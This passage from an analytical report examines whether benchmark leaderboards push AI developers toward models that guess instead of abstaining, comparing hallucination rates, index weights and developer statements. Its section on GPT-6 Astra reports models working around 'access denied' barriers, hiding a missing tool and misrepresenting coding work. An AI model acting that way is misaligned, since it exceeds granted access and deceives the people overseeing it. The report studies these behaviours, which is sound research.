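These cases are evidence against the idea that a developer will release whichever model ranks highest. They provide less evidence about how developers choose among models that pass the safety tests. If several candidates pass, the developer still needs some other way to pick one, and may use benchmark scores. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra also may not have measured guessing. A model that stays within its instructions and does not deceive anyone on purpose can still invent facts, such as a person's date of birth.

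### Whether abstention was among the things tuned

There is good evidence that benchmarks affect training, and at least one confirmed case of a company tuning a model for a ranking. But a developer can tune for a ranking without changing how often the model abstains. Meta's Arena version is known to have differed in length, formatting and emoticons. The newer models in the test-task study were better at picking an option from a list. That might lead them to always give an answer, but the researchers did not test for this.

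Choosing between model versions by their Arena scores would probably do little to discourage abstention. Going by Pasch's data, technical refusals might lower a model's win rate by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 4 points on Arena's scale. A developer could not reliably detect such a small drop in a short private test, since Cohere's two identical models differed by 17 points through luck alone. Training on the votes could have a larger effect, because a reward model can turn a slight preference against expressions of doubt into a heavy penalty, as Zhou and colleagues found.

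Accuracy tests penalise abstention more. If a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, a model that abstains on 4% of the questions scores 0.8 points lower than if it had guessed. Xu and colleagues found that the median rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was also 0.8 points. On a factual benchmark with equally close competition, abstaining that often could drop a model from first place. This could happen even if the gap between the top models were mostly due to chance, because most rankings print the scores without correcting for it.

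Yet developers can choose among versions of a model by accuracy and still end up with one that abstains. The Olmo 3 team chose largely by accuracy, and its final 7-billion-parameter model declined to write many of the biographies in Becker and colleagues' test. The rejected versions might have declined more or less often, so without their abstention rates we cannot tell whether the selection favoured guessing.

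The same information is missing for the 27 versions that Meta tried on Arena. Singh and colleagues came close to a suitable experiment with their three Cohere models, which differed only in how much Arena data they had trained on. They compared the models' win rates and MMLU accuracy, but did not report how often each one answered "I don't know".

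## What happened when a leading index began to penalise wrong answers

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added the AA-Omniscience test to its Intelligence Index, which made part of a model's score depend on how it behaved when it did not know an answer. Developers pay attention to this company's results. In a recorded talk, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), co-founder George Cameron said that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all referred to them at recent launches.

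The change is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment, in which an outside event alters an incentive and researchers can observe the effects. If models guess because of public rankings, those released after January should abstain more than earlier ones. The experiment is imperfect because the new rule applied to every developer at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

### How the test scores a guess

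Artificial Analysis' announcement of *AA-Omniscience* (16 November 2025) describes 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python data libraries. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, according to the accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer without search tools, and another language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

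The test's main result is a net score between −100 and 100. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer deducts one, and an abstention counts as zero. With this error penalty of 1, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being correct is above the threshold of 1/2.

In its announcement, Artificial Analysis makes much the same case against accuracy-only grading as Kalai and colleagues. It also published 600 of the questions to help developers build more reliable models.

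At launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook all three with a net score of 13. It led because it gave more correct answers, though it still rarely abstained. It answered 54% of the questions correctly and about 40% wrongly, so its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was 88%. A model that usually guesses when it does not know the answer can therefore still rank first on a net score with a modest penalty.

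### What the index pays for abstaining

The Intelligence Index counts accuracy and the "non-hallucination rate" (1 minus the hallucination rate) as two separate components instead of using the net score. In version 5.0, the official methodology weights them at 10% and 5% respectively, confirming Raschka's breakdown.

Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, its accuracy is 60%, which earns 6 index points. Because it never abstains, every question it misses counts as a wrong answer, and it earns nothing for avoiding hallucination. If it instead abstains when it doesn't know, its accuracy falls to 50%, which earns 5 points, but its hallucination rate is zero, which earns another 5, for a total of 10 points instead of 6.

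The same model would have gained from abstaining under every version of the index that included the test. VentureBeat reports the weights for version 4.0, and the methodology lists the weights for the other versions.

| Index version | In use | Accuracy weight | Non-hallucination weight | Points for guessing | Points for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 3.8 | 9.4 |
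| 4.1 | June to September 2026 | 8% | 4% | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September to October 2026 | 10% | 5% | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 5.0 | Since October 2026 | 10% | 5% | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The reward for abstaining started at its highest, 5.6 points, and fell to 3.2 in June. It has been 4 points since Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 on 4 September.

Real models do not choose between guessing everything and guessing nothing. With accuracy *C* and hallucination rate *H*, both written as fractions, the test contributes

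10*C* + 5(1 − *H*)

points to the index under the current weights. Answering one more doubtful question, with probability *p* of being right, raises this only if *p* is greater than

1 / [2(1 − *C*) + (1 − *H*)].

For a model that is right half the time and abstains the rest of the time, the threshold is 1/2, the same as under the net score. If it instead answers wrongly on half of the questions it doesn't get right, the threshold rises to 2/3. The index therefore discourages further guessing most strongly in models that already guess a lot.

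Under this formula, correctly answering a question it would otherwise have skipped can also slightly lower a model's score. This would happen to a model with 59% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 92%, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis' tests, because its threshold is above 1. The extra correct answer leaves fewer questions that the model didn't get right, so its wrong answers make up a larger share of them and its hallucination rate rises.

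A low hallucination rate is not evidence that a model knows much. A program that abstained on every question would earn the full 5 points for avoiding hallucination, the same number of points as a model that answered every question and got half of them right. Very small models come close to this. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

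### How four points compare with the gaps between models

Leading models' scores often differ by less than the 4 points in the example. When version 4.0 appeared, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In July the top three companies' best models scored 60, 59 and 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By the end of September, under yet another set of weights, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.

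The improvements developers made were worth less than 4 points, but that was enough to change the rankings. Google cut the hallucination rate from 88% in Gemini 3 Pro to 50% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is worth 2.4 points at a weight of 6.25%. Adding those points to Gemini 3 Pro's January score would have brought it roughly level with GPT-5.2 in first place.

OpenAI also gained about 2 points from a lower hallucination rate when it replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 51%. Astra scored 6 points more than Sol overall and tied for first place. Without the lower hallucination rate, it would have been about 2 points behind. A 19-point improvement on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, contributed almost as much.

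The incentive is limited because a developer can also gain 2 points by improving the model's coding or office work, which most of the index rewards and customers may value more. An error penalty on one test out of nine or ten gives developers a reason to reduce guessing but doesn't force them to.

### Hallucination rates by developer

The table shows hallucination rates on the original 6,000 questions, arranged by when each model appeared on the index or, in the first column, shortly before. Most figures come from Artificial Analysis or press reports of its results. The rates for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from a Hacker News discussion, *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, and are less reliable.

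| Developer | November 2025 to January 2026 | February to April 2026 | June to August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | – | Gemini 4 Argon: 15% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 51% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92% | GPT-6 Astra: 51%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 54% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 58% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5: 50% | Claude Fable 5.1: about 73% (implied) |
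| xAI | Grok 4: about 60–65% (implied) | Grok 4.20: 17% | – | – |
| Xiaomi | – | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 25% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | GLM-5.2: 28% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 94% | – |

The implied rates come from other published scores. For example, Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, so it answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly. That is 73% of the questions it did not get right, give or take a few points for rounding.

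Google's record fits the leaderboard explanation best. Its hallucination rate fell at both steps, though at the second its accuracy fell too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon's accuracy was 50%, 5 points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 13 points lower than GPT-6 Astra's. On a factual leaderboard that scored accuracy alone, Argon would have ranked below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the index weights, Argon gained about 1.8 points from its lower hallucination rate and lost 0.5 from its lower accuracy.

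xAI's rate also fell sharply, from roughly 60% or more for Grok 4 to 17% for the better of two Grok 4.20 versions that Artificial Analysis listed in April. OpenAI and Anthropic moved both ways. OpenAI's rate rose from 51% to 92% while the index was penalising wrong answers, then returned to where it had started. Anthropic's rate fell by 22 points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, but Opus 5 gave back 14 of them.

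Fable 5.1 belongs to a different, more capable line than Opus, so the last comparison in Anthropic's row is weaker. Fable 5.1 still tied for first place in September, despite a higher hallucination rate than any Opus model in the table. The Chinese models' hallucination rates ranged from 25% to 94% within a few months, and all three developers faced the same index.

### Timing

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview on 19 February 2026, three months after AA-Omniscience appeared and less than two months after the test was added to the index. Post-training changes can take weeks, so Google could have been responding to the index. A response to the test itself is more plausible, since Gemini 3 Pro's 88% had been public since November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy was about the same as its predecessor's and that Google provided access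 before release. The early access shows that Google was in touch with the testers, but not that their ranking motivated the change.

The explanation fits OpenAI's timing much less well. In April, GPT-5.5 topped the version of the index that rewarded abstention most, despite a high hallucination rate that The Decoder called its weak spot. Matching Claude Opus 4.7's rate would have added about 3 points to GPT-5.5's score, but OpenAI may have felt little need for them while it was in first place.

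That excuse no longer applied by July, when GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by a single point. Under the weights then in use, a hallucination rate of 51%, which Astra achieved two months later, would have added 1.6 points to Sol's score and probably put it in front. OpenAI either did not want the points enough, did not yet know how to gain them without losing others, or had too little time. The index had by then rewarded abstention for about half a year without visibly reducing guessing by OpenAI's models.

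The increase in the weights in September cannot explain Astra's improvement either. Artificial Analysis already listed Astra among its results on the day it announced version 4.2, so OpenAI had trained the model before it could respond to the new weights. Earlier versions of the index could still have influenced that training. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's accuracy rose by 4 points as its hallucination rate fell, so OpenAI did not have to choose between the two components.

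Anthropic's rates were comparatively low before the index counted them. At the November launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, below 30%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus, both at 48%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had a rate of 51%. Evidently, a developer could produce a model that often abstained even though the main rankings gave no credit for abstaining.

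Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose after the index had cut the weight on non-hallucination from 6.25% to 4%, as we would expect if leaderboards influenced developers. But the extra 14 percentage points lowered Opus 5's score by only about 0.6 index points, and *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest, reports that it still took first place with 61 points. It seems unlikely that Anthropic retrained its model to guess more because the weight of one component fell by 2.25 percentage points.

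Other influences on developers changed during the same months. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues had appeared two months before the test, and *Nature* published its successor in April 2026. Customers were complaining about invented facts, and developers give their own reasons for their choices. Even if every company's rate had fallen steadily, the index would have been only one of several possible causes. The mixed record is more informative because it rules out a strong and uniform response to the new incentive, although Google or xAI alone could still have responded.

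### New questions and a new grader

The test's results page now lists Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate as 4% rather than 15%, but the lower figure comes from a different set of questions, so it isn't evidence of further progress. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous questions and those with errors. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

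A series of 88%, 50% and 4% therefore exaggerates what Google did. On the original questions the figures are 88%, 50% and 15%, still a very large fall.

Corrected questions could especially help a cautious model. With 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15%, Argon answered only 7.5% of the original questions wrongly. If the answer key was faulty for even a few in every hundred questions, many of Argon's recorded hallucinations may have been correct answers. The same faults would barely change the rate of a model that got 40% of the questions wrong. This could be one reason Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, but the company has not broken the change down by type of question.

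Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, the highest of any model. These figures imply an accuracy of about 59%. Argon's accuracy on the same questions must be below 48%, or its net score would have put it among the top three. Gemini 4 Carbon thus guesses somewhat more often than Argon when it doesn't know the answer, but it knows the answer more often. On the index, this extra accuracy outweighs the 7-point difference in hallucination rate.

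Claude Fable 5.1 appears on both versions, so it is a useful check on the new questions. Its scores imply a rate of about 69% on version 1.1 and 73% on the original, a difference within rounding error. So not every model that guessed on the original questions became cautious on the new ones.

The results page also compares the published questions in version 1.1 with the private ones. Across 86 models, the correlation between net scores on the two sets was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis made the comparison when version 1.1 came out, before developers had had time to train on its public set, so the close match is not evidence that they avoid doing so. It does show that the public questions are a fair sample, and it will make later training on them easier to detect.

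A change of grader also complicates comparisons over time. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began using GPT-5.6 Luna to grade AA-Omniscience, replacing a Gemini model that had replaced an older one. Most models moved by less than a point on the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but small changes in the index could hide large changes in hallucination rates. Because non-hallucination is weighted at 4%, a model's hallucination rate would have to move by 25 percentage points to shift the index by one point.

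The safest comparisons are therefore those that Artificial Analysis made between two models in the same report, as it did for Google's fall from 88% to 50% and OpenAI's fall from 92% to 51%. OpenAI's return to its earlier level of 51% is a less safe comparison because different models graded GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether caution carries over to other tests

If developers had trained their models mainly to do well on AA-Omniscience, the improvement might be limited to short factual questions like those in the index. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether models that do well on the index also make fewer false claims in longer conversations. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources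 for its factual claims.

The researchers then sampled five claims from each reply. A judging system looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or did not support the claim. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions and graded each reply as a whole. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, but this check covered only 10 replies.

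The HalluHard "hallucination rate", unlike the one on the index, is the share of checked claims, or of programming replies, that contain a hallucination. Abstentions make no claims, so they are not counted. Greater knowledge directly lowers this rate, whereas the AA-Omniscience rate measures only how a model responds to questions it does not answer correctly.

The two tests rank models very differently. The five models below had no web search. The third column restates their AA-Omniscience results as the share of attempted answers that were wrong, ignoring partly correct ones, because this share is closer to what HalluHard measures.

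| Model | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of attempts | HalluHard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 43% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 43% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | – | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 45% | 69.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26–28% | – | 79.5% |

Haiku had the best hallucination rate at the AA-Omniscience launch but has the worst HalluHard rate of the five. Gemini 3 Pro, which was among the models that guessed most often on the index, did almost as well on HalluHard as Opus 4.5. The third column explains much of this mismatch. Gemini guessed far more often than Opus but also answered more questions correctly, so an answer from either had about the same chance of being wrong. A low hallucination rate on the index does not mean that a user can trust a given answer more.

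HalluHard also does little to encourage abstention, since every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To test abstention separately, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on invented items and struggled more with real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that partial knowledge of an item makes a model more likely to guess. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more when it reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

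HalluHard cannot show whether the large falls of 2026 carried over, because its newest models are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, GLM-5.2's reported rate of 28% on AA-Omniscience would make it one of the more cautious models of its size, but the HalluHard results cover GLM-4.7 instead, with a rate of 77.1%. That figure could serve as a baseline for testing GLM-5.2, but it does not show whether the later model improved.

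The recast measure suggests that the later changes were more than cosmetic. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 43% of the questions it attempted wrongly, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13% for Argon. OpenAI's figure fell from 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23% for GPT-6 Astra. Users would notice similar falls if they occurred outside the test.

The Arctic science test provides some evidence about OpenAI's models from outside the index. Two GPT-5.6 models almost never abstained on answerable questions, while the model listed as ChatGPT Astra abstained on most of them. If that model is GPT-6 Astra, the change on AA-Omniscience reflects a broader change in behaviour. Google's models seldom abstained on the Arctic test, so it provides no similar evidence of a broader change for Google.

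Web search may matter more to users than any of these changes in training. On HalluHard, it cut the hallucination rate of Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. It reduced wrong references much more than false descriptions of real sources. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its sources still failed to support 51.6% of its claims.

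## What developers say about why they set abstention as they do

The rises and falls in hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' index do not show what any company intended. Developers describe some of their intentions in behaviour specifications, which set out how a model should act, and in the system cards and launch posts that accompany a release.

### OpenAI's ranking of answers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. The 27 October 2025 version ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This stated preference conflicts with the binary grading that most benchmarks use, which gives the last three outcomes the same score.

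OpenAI bases its abstention policy on what users need. It wants the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could cost money or cause physical harm. It does not cite test scores or rankings as reasons for the policy.

OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. The table shows two invented sets of values that are both consistent with the ranking, and the best policy for each.

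| Outcome or policy | Cautious values | Bold values |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −0.1 |
| Abstain if the chance of being right is below | 38% | 5% |
| Answer without hedging if it is above | 88% | 33% |

Under the bold values, a model should guess at almost everything and state many of its guesses as facts. Two models could therefore follow the same ranking and abstain at very different rates.

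OpenAI's worked examples narrow the range somewhat. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin". The hash is a string of characters that a model is unlikely to have memorised, so OpenAI wants the model to admit that it isn't sure and recommend a suitable tool. A wrong hash breaks the rules even if the model introduces it with "I believe".

OpenAI discourages both bluffing and giving up without trying. In its example of a hard competition mathematics problem, replying "This question is too hard for me" breaks the rules, as does giving a confident wrong solution. Describing several failed attempts is only a minor fault, as is offering a flawed solution while pointing out the doubtful step. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name on the label rather than simply reply that it can't answer.

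The section on uncertainty is a "guideline", the level of instruction that is easiest to override. Context alone can do it, so a model might give its best guess when asked a quiz question. A separate rule against factual errors has more authority, and only an explicit instruction can override it. This rule requires a model that isn't confident to look the answer up, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer.

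### How closely the models follow it

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured the gap with 596 short test conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply on a seven-point scale, and only the top two grades counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the tests, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

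These figures indicate little about abstention. There are fewer than three conversations for each of the 225 requirements, and the published results do not report uncertainty separately. A model could guess constantly and still score in the high 80s. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not weight the tests by importance or by how often such situations arise. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, which may have raised its score.

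### Why GPT-5.5 guessed so readily

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, six months after the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the model had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and abstained or was partly right on only about 6%.

OpenAI's own ranking does not clearly rule this out. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, GPT-5.5 did better than a model that always abstained, as long as the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about 1.5 points. It would probably have scored higher by declining the questions it was least sure of, but the Model Spec gives no numerical threshold for how sure it should be before answering.

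OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives no reason for the guessing and no abstention rate. Its section on hallucination covers one test, on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per reply. If the 23% means that the chance of a claim being wrong fell by that much, and errors are independent, GPT-5.5 must have made roughly a fifth to a quarter more claims per reply.

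One of the two measures rewards abstention, because it counts "I don't know" as a reply without errors. The other counts correct claims, so abstaining adds nothing to it. GPT-5.5 improved a lot on the second measure but hardly at all on the first. This fits its result on AA-Omniscience, where it answered more questions correctly than its rivals but seldom abstained.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used it to write new replies to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The results suggested that it fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. It released the model and promised to investigate.

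The Model Spec suggests one reason why OpenAI might not have worried much about AA-Omniscience. It says a model should often search when it is unsure of a fact. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI treats giving an out-of-date figure from memory as a violation and searching the web as the right response. AA-Omniscience does not allow searching, and a company that expects its model to have a search tool may put less effort into how the model behaves without one.

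Another possible explanation is the model's intended use. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as a model for complex work that needs less guidance and keeps going until it has finished. Training a model to persist could also make it less willing to stop and say "I don't know". OpenAI does not make this connection, but its next flagship model provides some evidence for it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the habit of pressing on

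OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where a model ought to stop. In one test, the model runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error while doing office work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. In another test, the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. Sol also misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra.

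Between the same two models, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% to 51%. Admitting that a search tool is broken is similar to admitting that one doesn't know a fact, so a single change in training may have produced both improvements. OpenAI treats deception in these tests as a plausible sign of a general tendency to prioritize finishing the task. But the two models differ in many ways, and neither deception test requires the model to recall an obscure fact.

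OpenAI says it teaches its models the principles of the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the view that training rewards matter more than leaderboard rankings, but OpenAI is explaining alignment in general and does not apply the explanation to hallucination.

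In the card's brief section on hallucination, OpenAI reports that on conversations flagged by users, Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had reported. The gains were largest at the settings where the model reasons least. OpenAI does not say whether the improvement came from greater knowledge, more searching or more abstention.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with other results, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. These scores count problems solved, so a model cannot improve them by declining to answer.

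### GPT-5.5 Instant and the errors users report

OpenAI was more specific about factual errors when it released GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that became ChatGPT's default, in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of difficult prompts:

- prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts;
- conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors;
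- hard medical, legal and financial prompts, chosen because correct answers are especially important to users in those fields.

A language model with web access checked the claims in each reply. OpenAI reports significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters gives the company's figures as 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on the high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations.

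The choice of prompts is better evidence of what OpenAI valued than a general statement of principle, because building such tests takes work. OpenAI says it used the flagged conversations to focus on cases where errors had harmed the user experience. This supports the view that product feedback influences how developers treat false answers, and here it pushed towards fewer of them.

It is less clear whether the feedback led to more abstention. A model can make fewer false claims by knowing more, searching more, saying less or admitting ignorance, and OpenAI does not separate their effects. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the average reply grew from 1,724 to 1,922 characters, so shorter replies probably don't explain the improvement, at least in medicine. The flagged conversations also favour a new model to some extent, because users flagged them when earlier models failed.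 A model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it made as many errors elsewhere.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant came out within two weeks of each other, under the same published principles. OpenAI gave more attention to factual errors in Instant, the default model for ordinary ChatGPT users, than in the larger GPT-5.5, which was competing for first place in the rankings. One would expect this if the product mattered more to these decisions than the rankings did. But OpenAI tested both models on flagged conversations, and the comparison does not show how often Instant abstains.

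### Anthropic's net score

Anthropic's published tests deal with guessing more directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual tests that Anthropic ran without web search: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an internal set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. Anthropic sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and uncertain. Its main measure was a net score that subtracted one point for each incorrect answer, like the score Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Omniscience.

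On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. It got the other 27.0% wrong, for a net score of about 33. If it had guessed on the questions it was unsure about and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would have risen by about 3 points and its net score would have fallen by about 6. A team comparing versions of the model by net score would therefore have had a reason to keep the one that abstained.

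However, the penalty did not produce a very cautious model. Mythos Preview's hallucination rate on these questions, as Artificial Analysis defines it, was about 68%, meaning that when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Anthropic's use of AA-Omniscience shows that the company had made a test from a prominent public index part of its own evaluations, but not that the test guided training. Its internal test is better evidence of its motives. Only Anthropic has the questions, so nobody can use them to rank it against competitors, and the company presumably wrote them to find out how its models perform. Its models also had comparatively low hallucination rates before the index began to count hallucinations, which suggests that the index was not its original reason for caring about guessing.

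### What Google credits for its improvements

The large fall in Gemini's hallucination rate in February 2026 is the change that best fits the leaderboard explanation. Yet Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, does not mention hallucination, abstention or Artificial Analysis. Its main evidence is a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's.

Google attributes the model's rapid improvement to "your feedback and the pace of progress". The feedback could have been users' complaints about invented facts, but it could equally have been about coding or design, which take up most of the post.

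Google passed up a chance to publicise its higher rank on the index. This counts slightly against the idea that it reduced guessing in order to climb the index, because a higher rank is valuable mainly when people hear about it. But Artificial Analysis publicised the improvement, and Google may not have wanted to remind customers how often its previous model made things up.

Gemini 4 Argon reduced the rate much further. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) mainly assesses severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Its alignment chapter covers cheating and overreach, where a model exploits loopholes in its instructions or goes beyond them. The Astra results suggest that these problems are related to bluffing, but a model that does neither can still invent a fact, such as a date of birth.

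### How many documents give a reason

The table covers seven documents from OpenAI and Google. The last column lists any reason the company gave for how often its models abstain.

| Document | Factual test reported | Abstention rate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 System Card | SimpleQA | Can be calculated | A training reward for admitting that a task is impossible |
| OpenAI's summary of the hallucination preprint | SimpleQA | Yes | A principle: humility |
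| Model Spec | None | No | A principle: users' interests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro launch post | None | No | None |
| GPT-5.5 System Card | Flagged conversations | No | None |
| GPT-5.5 Instant System Card | Flagged, fact-heavy and high-stakes prompts | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra System Card | Flagged conversations | No | None |

Two documents cite a principle to explain the developer's choices about abstention, one cites a training reward, and four give no reason. None cites user feedback as a reason for abstaining more or less, although three of those four describe using feedback to choose test questions and the fourth credits it with improvements in general. The training reward described in the GPT-5 card helps explain how the model learned to admit failure, but not why OpenAI wanted it to.

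No company cites a leaderboard ranking as its reason for how it set abstention. OpenAI says that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers in general to build models that guess, but it does not apply this claim to any of its own models. When it explains its own position, it calls abstaining part of humility, one of its core values.

Of the documents counted, only the GPT-5 card describes training a model directly to admit when it can't do something. The count doesn't include Z.ai, Xiaomi or DeepSeek, so it doesn't show whether a deliberate policy explains the wide gap between their models' hallucination rates. Developers who release their models' weights can often describe training in more detail, as the Olmo 3 team did, and a reward for abstaining would be easier to identify in a detailed report.

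### What the silence is worth

A company that trained its model to guess in order to rank higher would have little reason to say so. Zuckerberg's remarks about Arena were unusual, and he made them in an interview after the results had embarrassed Meta. The absence of such admissions from system cards is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that leaderboards influence how developers set abstention.

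Statements of principle are weak evidence too, because they are easy to make. They also don't explain why OpenAI's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose sharply and then fell back after the company had published its ranking of answers. If that ranking stayed the same, something else must have changed, such as the training data, the rewards, or how much weight the company gave the principle when it conflicted with other goals.

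The tests that a company reports are more informative, because they show what its staff could see when they decided to release a model. The three OpenAI cards from 2026 include results on false claims but apparently not the share of questions that a model declined. If OpenAI's teams relied on the same measures internally, abstention could have risen or fallen as an unintended side effect of other work. That would explain the erratic record at least as well as any of the deliberate motives, though OpenAI may have tracked abstention privately.

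Public leaderboards did not force OpenAI to leave abstention out of its own scoring. OpenAI complains that accuracy dominates model cards as well as leaderboards, but developers write their own model cards and can score a test however they like. OpenAI adjusted its scoring of HealthBench, where longer replies tend to earn more points. Its 2026 cards deduct 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-5.5's score from 58.4 to 56.5. OpenAI does not tell the models about this deduction, and Kalai and colleagues advise against hiding penalties in this way when they apply to wrong answers. OpenAI was willing to report a lower score for its new model to stop rewarding padding, and it could have added a similar penalty for wrong answers to the factual tests in the same cards.

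## Whether binary training rewards are themselves a product of benchmarks

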